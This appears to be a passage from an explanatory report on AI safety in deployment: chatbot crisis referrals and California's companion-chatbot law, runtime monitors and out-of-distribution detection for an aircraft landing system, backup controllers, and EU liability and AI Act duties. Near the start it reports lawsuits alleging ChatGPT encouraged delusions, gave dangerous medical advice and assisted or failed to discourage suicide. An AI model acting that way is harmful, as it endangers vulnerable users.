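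ChatGPT also refers people to crisis lines, such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI said it was exploring ways for users to reach therapists and contacts they trust. Like Waymo's remote assistance, these referrals work only if enough people are available to answer. NEDA promoted a chatbot while closing the helpline that the chatbot could have referred its most troubled users to.

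### California's law and the state lawsuits

California made some of these measures compulsory with Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "companion chatbots", AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that serve only for customer service, among others. An operator must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
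- have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service
- remind users whom it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

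The referral procedure is likely to help more than the reminder. A three-hour interval is easy to enforce, but none of the experiments on long conversations suggests that the risk begins at three hours, and someone who talks for an hour every night may never reach it. The annual figures will be hard to interpret, because a high number of referrals could mean good detection or many false alarms, and the count leaves out people the chatbot failed to refer. The law does not require operators to test their safeguards in long conversations.

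State governments have also sued OpenAI, first Florida in June 2026 and then eight more state attorneys general on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

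If the allegations about suicide are true, ChatGPT's replies probably broke OpenAI's own policy and so were not what was specified. The claim that OpenAI misled people about safety instead concerns what the company told users about the conditions in which its safeguards work. OpenAI's statement of August 2025 could help either side, because it is evidence both that the company knew its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations and that it had said so publicly.

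## Monitors for a vision-based landing system: detecting that conditions are outside the design

The designers of a system that guides an aircraft to a runway by camera can list the distances, angles and weather it is meant for, and software can check these conditions during the approach. A general chat model has no such list of safe conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of monitor on the landing task. Together the monitors caught about half of the system's errors, but also rejected nearly two-fifths of the images it had handled correctly.

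### The task and its operational design domain

In vision-based landing, a computer works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026).

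Dario's team, from French research laboratories and the aerospace company Thales, studied the first step, finding the runway in the image. They used YOLOv5-n, a small neural network that draws a box around the runway. Their operational design domain had four conditions: the runway has its usual markings; it is fully visible; the weather is clear and it is daytime; and the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. Six ranges define the cone.

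| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Sideways path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

Only 64 percent of the training images in the public dataset were inside this cone. The researchers removed the others, trained the network on images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The test images were synthetic and included some from outside the cone.

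### Three monitors, step by step

The *range monitor* checks the operating conditions for each image by comparing six values, which describe the aircraft's position and attitude, with their permitted ranges. In flight, satellite navigation and gyroscopes would supply these values. If any value is outside its range, the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it. Engineers can read and verify every rule.

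The *image monitor* checks for out-of-distribution inputs. It calculates four numbers from each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edge detail. The researchers fitted a curve to the distribution of each number across the training images and set cutoffs at the extremes, for example the outermost 1 percent. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four numbers falls beyond a cutoff.

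The *feature monitor* checks values inside the network. The researchers ran the network on the training images and, for each correct detection, recorded the values in the last layer before the output. They grouped similar records and defined a "box" around each group by the lowest and highest value in each position. In use, the monitor rejects a detection whose values lie outside all the boxes.

This last monitor is meant to find the limits of the network's competence, which may differ from the limits of its training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and the perfect monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs outside that set. Nobody can build that monitor directly, because it would need the right answer for every image. But the definition is a useful standard, because a network may be correct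 on an unfamiliar image and wrong on a familiar one.

### What the monitors caught

Dario and colleagues counted the network as wrong if it missed the runway, boxed something else, or drew a box that overlapped the true one too little. By this fairly strict test, it was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images. The table gives percentages of all test images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the other columns.

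| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Range | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Feature | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

The network was wrong on 20 percent of the images, so if a monitor rejected images at random, 20 percent of its rejections would be correct. The range and image monitors were hardly better than that. The feature monitor was clearly better, but it caught only a fifth of the errors.

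The three monitors' gains nearly add up, and the researchers conclude that the monitors complement one another. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three monitors that each rejected images at random, at the same rates, would also have caught mostly different errors. Together they would have caught errors on 8.6 percent of the images, compared with 9.7 percent for the actual monitors. The network was still wrong on 17.7 percent of the images that passed all three monitors.

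The comparison is somewhat unfair to the range monitor, which is meant to detect when the aircraft has left the conditions its designers allowed for. The network performed almost as well outside the cone as inside it, so a rejected correct answer is not always a false alarm. The aircraft may have been outside its envelope. The researchers chose a simple image monitor to illustrate the idea. Even so, they concluded that the monitors rejected too many usable images for a safety-critical system.

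In a second experiment, they altered the test images to imitate bad weather and camera faults, at three levels of severity. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the range monitor could not react. The table shows some of the results, again as percentages of all images.

| Images | Network wrong | Errors rejected by image monitor | Errors rejected by feature monitor | Correct answers rejected by image monitor |
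|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| Severe fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 8.0 | 66.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 13.4 |
| Severe noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 4.7 | 18.4 |

The image monitor correctly rejected every image with severe noise. The feature monitor let through nearly all of the errors on those images. It depends on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs.

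The image monitor had the opposite problem with frosted blur, which it failed to detect at medium severity. The blur almost doubled the network's errors, yet the monitor rejected 19.4 percent of the images, practically the same as the 19.1 percent it rejected when nothing was wrong. This is presumably because the blur left the four properties the monitor measures (brightness, saturation, entropy and edges) mostly within their usual ranges.

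### Conditions that the checks leave out

The operational design domain called for clear weather, but the range monitor had no weather data because the dataset contained none. A visibility sensor would fill that gap. Conditions that nobody listed are harder to guard against. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of a sensor mounting that wears out and vibrates more, and a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. In both cases, every listed value could stay within its range.

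Separate ranges also don't account for combinations of values. An aircraft 150 metres from the runway, rolled 10 degrees to one side and approaching at a sideways angle of 4 degrees, passes every check in the landing cone, even though the three values together might be unacceptable. Christensen, Köster and colleagues argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) that experts can often state the ranges but find it almost impossible to write down in advance how the quantities affect one another, especially where weather is involved.

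They propose to build the domain from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded condition *i* gives any new condition *x* an affinity α*ᵢ*(*x*), a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the two become less alike. The method combines them:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × ... × (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*))

If two recorded conditions give a new one affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the others give it almost none, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The new condition counts as inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold, which engineers set using recorded conditions they had held back. An unusual combination of values scores low even if each value is ordinary on its own. But the method can use only recorded quantities, so it does not help with the worn mounting.

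Software can also learn such rules from simulated failures. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) did this for a self-parking car and obtained speed limits that depend on light, fog, rain and sun angle. Engineers still have to check the rules. For one combination of light, fog and sun angle, one published rule forbids speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is light enough.

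### Confident answers to unfamiliar images

Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs rely on the model's confidence. The simplest and one of the most competitive scores is the *maximum softmax probability*:

*s*(*x*) = the largest of *p*(1 | *x*), *p*(2 | *x*), ..., *p*(*K* | *x*)

Here *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the model assigns to category *c* for input *x*, and *K* is the number of categories. The detector treats an input as unfamiliar if the score is below a threshold. Other detectors measure how far the model's internal features for an input are from its features for the training examples.

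*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither approach tests whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A model trained to tell cats from dogs must divide its probability between those two answers. Shown an aeroplane, it may give 98 percent to "dog" because the picture contains a shape that distinguishes dogs from cats. Conversely, a familiar photograph of a cat and a dog together can produce a low confidence score. In tests on 14 image models, detectors based on the models' outputs accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

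Features can also fail to separate new inputs from familiar ones, because a model learns only the distinctions its task requires. In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a distance-based detector did hardly better than chance.

The usual remedies helped only partly. Training a network to give low-confidence answers on a collection of odd images improved detection on most tests, but lowered accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions by more than 10 percent. Adding an "anything else" category worked only for things similar to the examples in it. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else", put bottles and cans in that category but not hamsters and mice. Methods that measure uncertainty about a model's parameters,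 such as comparing several copies of a network, become less useful for detection as the training data grow, because the uncertainty shrinks for all inputs. Very large models did better, but even the largest could not separate the features of some unfamiliar images from those of familiar ones.

Li and colleagues also question whether detection is the right aim when only the appearance of an input changes. A model that copes with fog would often be better than a monitor that rejects it. The landing results partly support this: in severe fog, the image monitor rejected 95 percent of the images, although the network was right on 71 percent. But these rejections seem reasonable, because the landing system's design excluded fog and 71 percent is a poor success rate for an aircraft.

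European aviation guidance calls for monitoring a model's inputs, its outputs and its internal picture of the situation. Valentin and colleagues at Stanford built a monitor for the last of these. They took a landing network that locates the runway's corners and broke its internal features into 512 simpler patterns. They classed a pattern as content, such as runway edges, if it appeared about equally often in images from four different sources, and as style if it was concentrated in one or two. Their monitor checks for 34 of the patterns, most of them content, and by default rejects an image unless enough of the 34 are present.

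Its score of 0.96 means that, given one image with the runway and one without, it ranks them correctly 96 percent of the time. This is a good result, but the test was easy because the images without the runway were crops that left out all four of its corners, so the network could not have found them. The test did not measure whether the monitor could detect when the network had misplaced the corners of a visible runway by a few pixels, which is the error that shifts the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

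### Familiar images whose meaning has changed

Suppose an airport has closed a runway for repairs but has not yet marked it as closed. The aircraft is inside the cone, the weather is clear and the image looks like the ones in training. The network correctly boxes the runway and its internal features are normal, so all three monitors accept the image even though the aircraft must not land there.

Hodge and colleagues call this a *concept shift*. The distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), stays the same, but the right answer for a given input, *p*(*y* | *x*), changes. A *covariate shift*, such as fog, is the reverse. A monitor that receives only the inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift. If it raised alarms on 1 percent of images before the change, it will do so on 1 percent afterwards, because the distribution of images is the same. Information about the change has to come from elsewhere, in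 this case from the notices that airports issue to pilots.

Detection has limits even when unfamiliar inputs look different. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm trained only on familiar examples can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, however many examples it is given. If the two kinds of input overlap, an input in the overlap could be either, and the training data don't show how often it is unfamiliar.

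Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can be impossible to learn even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be a familiar kind that the examples missed or something new. Infinitely many ways of dividing these inputs into familiar and new fit the same examples.

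They also found that detection is possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as the number of training examples grows.

These theorems show that a detector works only because of some assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones. They concern the worst case and do not show that detection will fail for any particular aircraft. The image monitor relied on unfamiliar images differing in brightness, saturation, entropy or edges. Severe noise produced such differences, but medium frosted blur mostly did not.

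### Why most alarms about rare conditions are wrong

Hodge and colleagues recommend writing a detector's requirements as numbers, for example a maximum rate of false alarms at a given rate of detection, which is better than asking for "a robust detector". But both rates can look good while most alarms are false, because conditions outside the design are rare, as psychosis and mania are among ChatGPT's users.

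Suppose a system is outside its envelope for one minute in 10,000. Its monitor catches 95 percent of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the others. In a million minutes of use:

minutes outside the envelope: 100, giving 95 correct alarms

minutes inside the envelope: 999,900, giving 9,999 false alarms

share of alarms that are correct: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 percent

Only about one alarm in 106 is correct. Catching all 100 minutes instead of 95 would hardly change this, but reducing false alarms would.

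| False alarms, as a share of normal minutes | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 49% |

An operator could wait for alarms in two consecutive minutes before acting. If the monitor's mistakes were independent from one minute to the next, this would raise the share of correct alarms to about 47 percent. The mistakes are probably not independent, because a harmless oddity that sets off the monitor, such as an unusually pale runway, will still be there a minute later. Waiting also leaves less time to act. An airliner at a typical approach speed of 140 knots covers the last three nautical miles in 77 seconds.

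Test results can hide the problem, because test sets usually contain a far larger share of difficult cases than ordinary use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the effect with a classifier that is right on 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. It scores 94 percent on a test set with nine cats to every dog and 86 percent on one with nine dogs to every cat. In the landing study, 38 percent of the feature monitor's rejections were right when the network was wrong on a fifth of the images. If the network were wrong on one image in 1,000, and the monitor's rates of detection and mistaken rejection stayed the same, about one rejection in 400 would be right.

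### When to stop

An alarm that is usually wrong may still be worth acting on if continuing would be disastrous and stopping would do little harm. For an aircraft on approach, stopping means going around, which is abandoning the landing, climbing and trying again. Let *p* be the probability that the system is outside its envelope, given everything the operator knows, including any alarm. Count the harm of continuing inside the envelope as zero.

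| | Inside the envelope | Outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | *Lc* |
| Stop | *C* | *Ls* |

The expected harm of continuing is *p* × *Lc*. The expected harm of stopping is (1 − *p*) × *C* + *p* × *Ls*. Stopping is better when

*p* × *Lc* > (1 − *p*) × *C* + *p* × *Ls*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* × (*C* + *Lc* − *Ls*) > *C*

If *Lc* is greater than *Ls*, the operator should therefore stop once

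*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *Lc* − *Ls*)

If *Lc* is no greater than *Ls*, stopping never helps, because it does at least as much harm as continuing when the system is outside its envelope and causes a loss of *C* when the system is inside.

The table applies the rule to a landing. The harm values are invented, and one unit is the harm of one needless go-around. The alarm is the one from the base-rate example, which raises *p* from 0.01 percent to 0.94 percent.

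| Situation | *C* | *Lc* | *Ls* | Stop once *p* exceeds | Go around after the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing is very dangerous | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.10% | Yes |
| Continuing is less dangerous | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1.1% | No |
| Fuel is low, so going around is dangerous too | 1 | 1,000 | 990 | 9.1% | No |
| Going around is more dangerous than landing | 1 | 1,000 | 1,200 | – | Never |

In the first situation, going around is right even though the alarm is wrong 99 times in 100. Over a million minutes, acting on every alarm would cause 9,999 units of harm through needless go-arounds and prevent 95 × 990 = 94,050. The same alarm is not worth acting on in the other three situations, so no single threshold is right for all of them. Designers can easily underestimate the harm of stopping, *Ls*, if they think of stopping as safe. It was not safe during the San Francisco blackout, when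 Waymo's stopped cars blocked junctions.

The rule also needs a probability, but most monitors produce only a score. A softmax score of 0.6 does not mean a 40 percent chance of being outside the envelope. To get *p*, engineers need to know how often the score occurs inside and outside the envelope and how common outside conditions are, which is usually what they have the least data on. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance offer a partial solution for their parking system. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, to estimate the probability that the car is detecting objects reliably from the measured light, rain, fog and speed. One minus that probability can serve as a rough *p*, and *Lc* then means the harm of continuing when detection is unreliable.

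The rule also treats each alarm separately, but people who see many false alarms change how they respond to the next one. If a hundred needless go-arounds would lead crews to switch the monitor off, those go-arounds do more than 100 units of harm.

### Switching to a simpler, verified controller

Instead of stopping, the vehicle can keep moving under the control of a simpler program, an arrangement called the *Simplex architecture*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify, a backup controller that they have shown to be safe, a monitor that detects an imminent breach of a safety limit, and a switch. The backup may be slower and less capable, but engineers can verify it because it only has to keep the vehicle safe. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation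 Models* (2026), the aim is to limit the learned controller's authority to times when the assumptions behind it hold, rather than to make the controller itself verifiable.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still rescue the vehicle. A warehouse robot moving at 10 metres a second, with a backup that simply brakes at 5 metres per second squared, needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another metre before the next check, so the backup must take over when an obstacle is less than 11 metres away. Like a hard limit on trading, the monitor does not need to identify why the learned controller is driving towards the obstacle, or whether its camera image is unfamiliar.

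But the backup also relies on assumptions about the environment. On a wet floor the robot might brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared and need 20 metres to stop, so a switch at 11 metres would come too late. If engineers always assume a wet floor, the backup will often take over needlessly on a dry one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates, while the system is running, the region from which a backup can recover in the current context, and chooses among several backups. This gives the learned controller more freedom in good conditions, but it again requires environment monitoring, because something has to detect that the floor is wet.

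Verifying a backup in advance can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. Such a system computes ahead of time where the backup's plan would lead and keeps the latest plan that passed the check, so it always has a safe one to return to. The researchers proved the method safe and applied it to groups of simulated F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks, where it prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

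All these designs depend on knowing the vehicle's position, which a landing camera may get wrong. If the backup gets its position from the same network, it will fly a verified path to the wrong place, much as the backup unit on Ariane 5 had the same fault as the active one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore extends the idea from control to perception, and recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors so that they are less likely to fail along with the main system. For a landing, the backup could work without a picture of the runway by following the radio beams that many airports provide, or by climbing away using gyroscopes and satellite navigation.

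A good backup also lowers the probability of being outside the envelope at which the aircraft should stop relying on the camera system. Suppose that switching to the radio beams needlessly is a tenth as harmful as going around needlessly, and that switching is as safe as going around when the camera system is outside its envelope. In the second situation in the landing table, where going around was not worthwhile, the threshold falls from 1.1 percent to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 100 − 10) ≈ 0.11 percent. After an alarm, the probability is 0.94 percent, which is above the new threshold, so the aircraft should switch.

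## European product liability and AI law: duties when conditions change after sale

If a monitor misses a change in conditions, or nobody acts on its alarm, a court may later have to decide who pays for the injuries. In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that companies first supply or put into use there after 8 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985. The original text covered products from after 9 December and left those from before 9 December under the old law, so neither law covered a product first sold on that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

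The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation. The EU's AI Act instead sets requirements that companies must meet before anyone is hurt.

### What makes a product defective

Under the Directive, software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mention AI systems and treat their providers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product for sale is liable for defects in that software.

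A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The expected level of safety is what the public at large may expect, regardless of what the buyer agreed to. In Jackson and Zave's terms, this test is much closer to the requirement (R) than to the specification (S). A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability by proving that its software met its specification exactly. It can escape liability if complying with a legal rule made the defect unavoidable, but a safety approval normally does not provide this defence because it permits a design without making it mandatory.

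Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions and the "reasonably foreseeable use" of the product. Foreseeable use covers the use the manufacturer intends, any other use that could result from lawful and easily predictable human behaviour, and some misuse, such as the mistakes of a machine operator who loses concentration. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer therefore gains little by writing a narrow operational design domain into the manual if it can predict that customers will use the product outside it.

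Two provisions favour the manufacturer. A better product or a later update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. A court may take a recall into account, but the recall creates no presumption of a defect.

### Control after the sale

A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This could be a strong defence when the environment has changed, because the product may have been safe enough on the day it was sold. But the Directive removes the defence if the defect is due to any of the following and the cause is within the manufacturer's control:

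- software, including updates
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety
- a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions
- a substantial modification of the product.

A product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, even if it never sends one. Most connected products therefore stay within the manufacturer's control for years.

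The recitals give live traffic data for a navigation system as an example of a related service, so a weather feed for a delivery robot would probably count too. Internet access does not count, but a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection may itself be defective. A robotaxi company would therefore find it hard to blame the mobile network for a dangerous stop.

The Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied a necessary one may have to pay for the resulting harm. It is unclear which updates this covers. The article refers broadly to updates that maintain safety, while its explanatory recital is mainly about security against hackers. An update that helps a robot cope with ice fits the article's wording. Only the article is binding, so the broader reading seems better, but manufacturers will probably argue for the narrower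 one.

### Undiscoverable defects and the burden of proof

A manufacturer is also exempt if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. The relevant period can last as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so knowledge that emerges after the sale may defeat the defence. Few of the failures in earlier sections would qualify for this exemption. A ground test, for example, would have exposed the overflow on Ariane 5.

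The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts can make this easier in four ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
- The court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- It also presumes one after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use, such as a glass bottle exploding.
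- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The presumption about malfunctions will rarely help a claimant when a system has behaved as specified, because nothing obviously malfunctioned. The last is more useful because the recitals give machine learning as an example of complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

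### Progress in the member states

Each member state must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only three had finished.

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
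| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the closest to adopting their laws and expected to do so in the autumn. Delay matters because a directive binds governments, and people generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to use the older national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

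The national laws will also differ. The Directive lets states withhold the defence for undiscoverable defects, and Finland will continue to do so. Germany keeps the defence except for genetically engineered products. The Finnish and Swedish drafts would ease the burden of proof at a lower threshold than the Directive's "excessive difficulties". Reed Smith doubts that the Directive allows this and thinks courts may have to decide.

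### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes between the *provider*, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it in its work. The duties most relevant here apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI that performs a safety function in some regulated products.

The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the Act's definitions. A system's *intended purpose* is the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". This is the closest legal equivalent of an operational design domain. The provider sets it out in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If a robot's manual restricts it to dry pavements but the brochure shows it driving through snow, the provider has undermined its own limit. When assessing risks,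 the provider must also consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that could result from foreseeable human behaviour.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. If they have reason to think that using the system *in accordance with the instructions* may create a risk, they must report this and suspend use.

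This last duty applies when the deployer still follows the instructions but the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which is a common kind of changed environment. Read literally, it does not cover a deployer that ignores the instructions, although that deployer is already breaching its duty to follow them.

The provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale. This is partly a legal duty to monitor the system's environment.

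A deployer can also take on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*. The same happens if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of an employee who uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs although Microsoft forbids it. A lawyer quoted there called these rules a potential "massive time bomb" because companies may become providers without realising it.

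The original provider then has to help the new one and, since the 2026 amendments, tell it about known limitations and failure modes. Neither duty applies if the original provider clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late.

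| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendments to the AI Act did not postpone the provider's duty to monitor a system after sale. But that duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendments did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so in practice the duty probably won't apply until those rules do.

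Systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, except for those intended for public authorities. The exemption covers a whole model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new duties. This rule is poorly suited to harms from a changed environment, because a system's surroundings can change completely while its design stays the same.

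The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), AI that only assists users or improves performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that plans a delivery robot's quickest route would probably not count, but software that detects pedestrians would.

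### A delivery robot on ice

In this hypothetical case, a European manufacturer sells 40 delivery robots to a supermarket chain in a northern city in October 2028. The robots have passed a safety assessment for dry pavements, and the manufacturer warns buyers in the manual not to use them on ice. It can update the robots' software and receives their logs. The supermarket keeps the robots running all winter. In January 2029, one of them brakes for a pedestrian, slides into her and breaks her hip.

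The robot travels at 6 km/h (1.67 metres per second) and brakes when a person is half a metre away. Its stopping distance depends on its speed *v*, the grip of the surface μ and gravity *g*:

stopping distance = *v*² ÷ (2 × μ × *g*)

dry pavement (μ = 0.6): 1.67² ÷ (2 × 0.6 × 9.81) ≈ 0.24 m

ice (μ = 0.1): 1.67² ÷ (2 × 0.1 × 9.81) ≈ 1.42 m

The robot met its specification, but the environment assumption that the pavement would be dry was false.

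A court would probably find the robot defective. The pedestrian never saw the manual, and it is easy to predict that a supermarket in a northern city will want deliveries in January. The manufacturer can argue that it sold a machine for dry pavements to a business that could read the manual, and that a ladder is not defective because someone ignores the label and stands it on ice. But a robot, unlike a ladder, can check the temperature and not set off if ice is likely. The manufacturer would have a better chance in a city where ice is rare.

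If the robot is defective, the pedestrian can claim the full amount from the manufacturer. The supermarket's disregard of the manual does not reduce her claim, and no contract between the two companies can limit it. Only her own carelessness could reduce it. Suppose her damages are €60,000 and a court considers the supermarket two-thirds responsible. She can still collect all €60,000 from the manufacturer, which may then recover €40,000 from the supermarket if national law allows. If the supermarket is bankrupt, the manufacturer bears the loss.

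The supermarket is not liable under the Directive merely for using the robot. It would count as a manufacturer if it presented itself as one by putting its name on the robots, so a large logo on the side carries a small legal risk. Otherwise the pedestrian would have to sue the supermarket under national law, usually for negligence. She would have a good case, because the supermarket ignored a clear instruction meant to prevent this kind of accident.

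### The gap in the robot's AI rules

A pavement robot is probably a machine legally, and since July 2026 most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The main framework will instead be the EU's machinery rules, which apply from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must add AI requirements to those rules by 2 August 2028.

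The amending regulation lists the parts of the AI Act that these additions must reflect, including the technical requirements for high-risk systems, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The robot's manufacturer should therefore have duties much like those of a provider. But the list omits Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. Unless other rules impose those duties, EU AI law would not require the supermarket to follow the manual, monitor the robots or stop using them. The supermarket would still have to take reasonable care under national law and meet the conditions of any permit from the city.

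This omission is unfortunate because the supermarket could see the ice each morning, while the manufacturer had to infer the conditions from logs and weather data. Article 26 would have required the supermarket to follow the manual and leave the robots inside.

### What the manufacturer's knowledge changes

Suppose robots of the same model had already knocked people over on icy pavements in two other cities. The table compares the manufacturer's position if it knew about those falls with its position if it did not.

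| | It knew | It did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Liability under the Directive | Liable if the robot was defective | The same |
| Defence that the defect was undiscoverable | Fails | Almost certainly fails, because a simple test on ice would have revealed the problem |
| Evidence for the pedestrian | The earlier reports, which a court can order it to disclose | Mainly the predictability of winter use |
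| Negligence claim under national law | Strong | Depends on whether it should have known |
| Likely division of the cost with the supermarket | The manufacturer bears more, especially if it gave no warning | The supermarket bears more |

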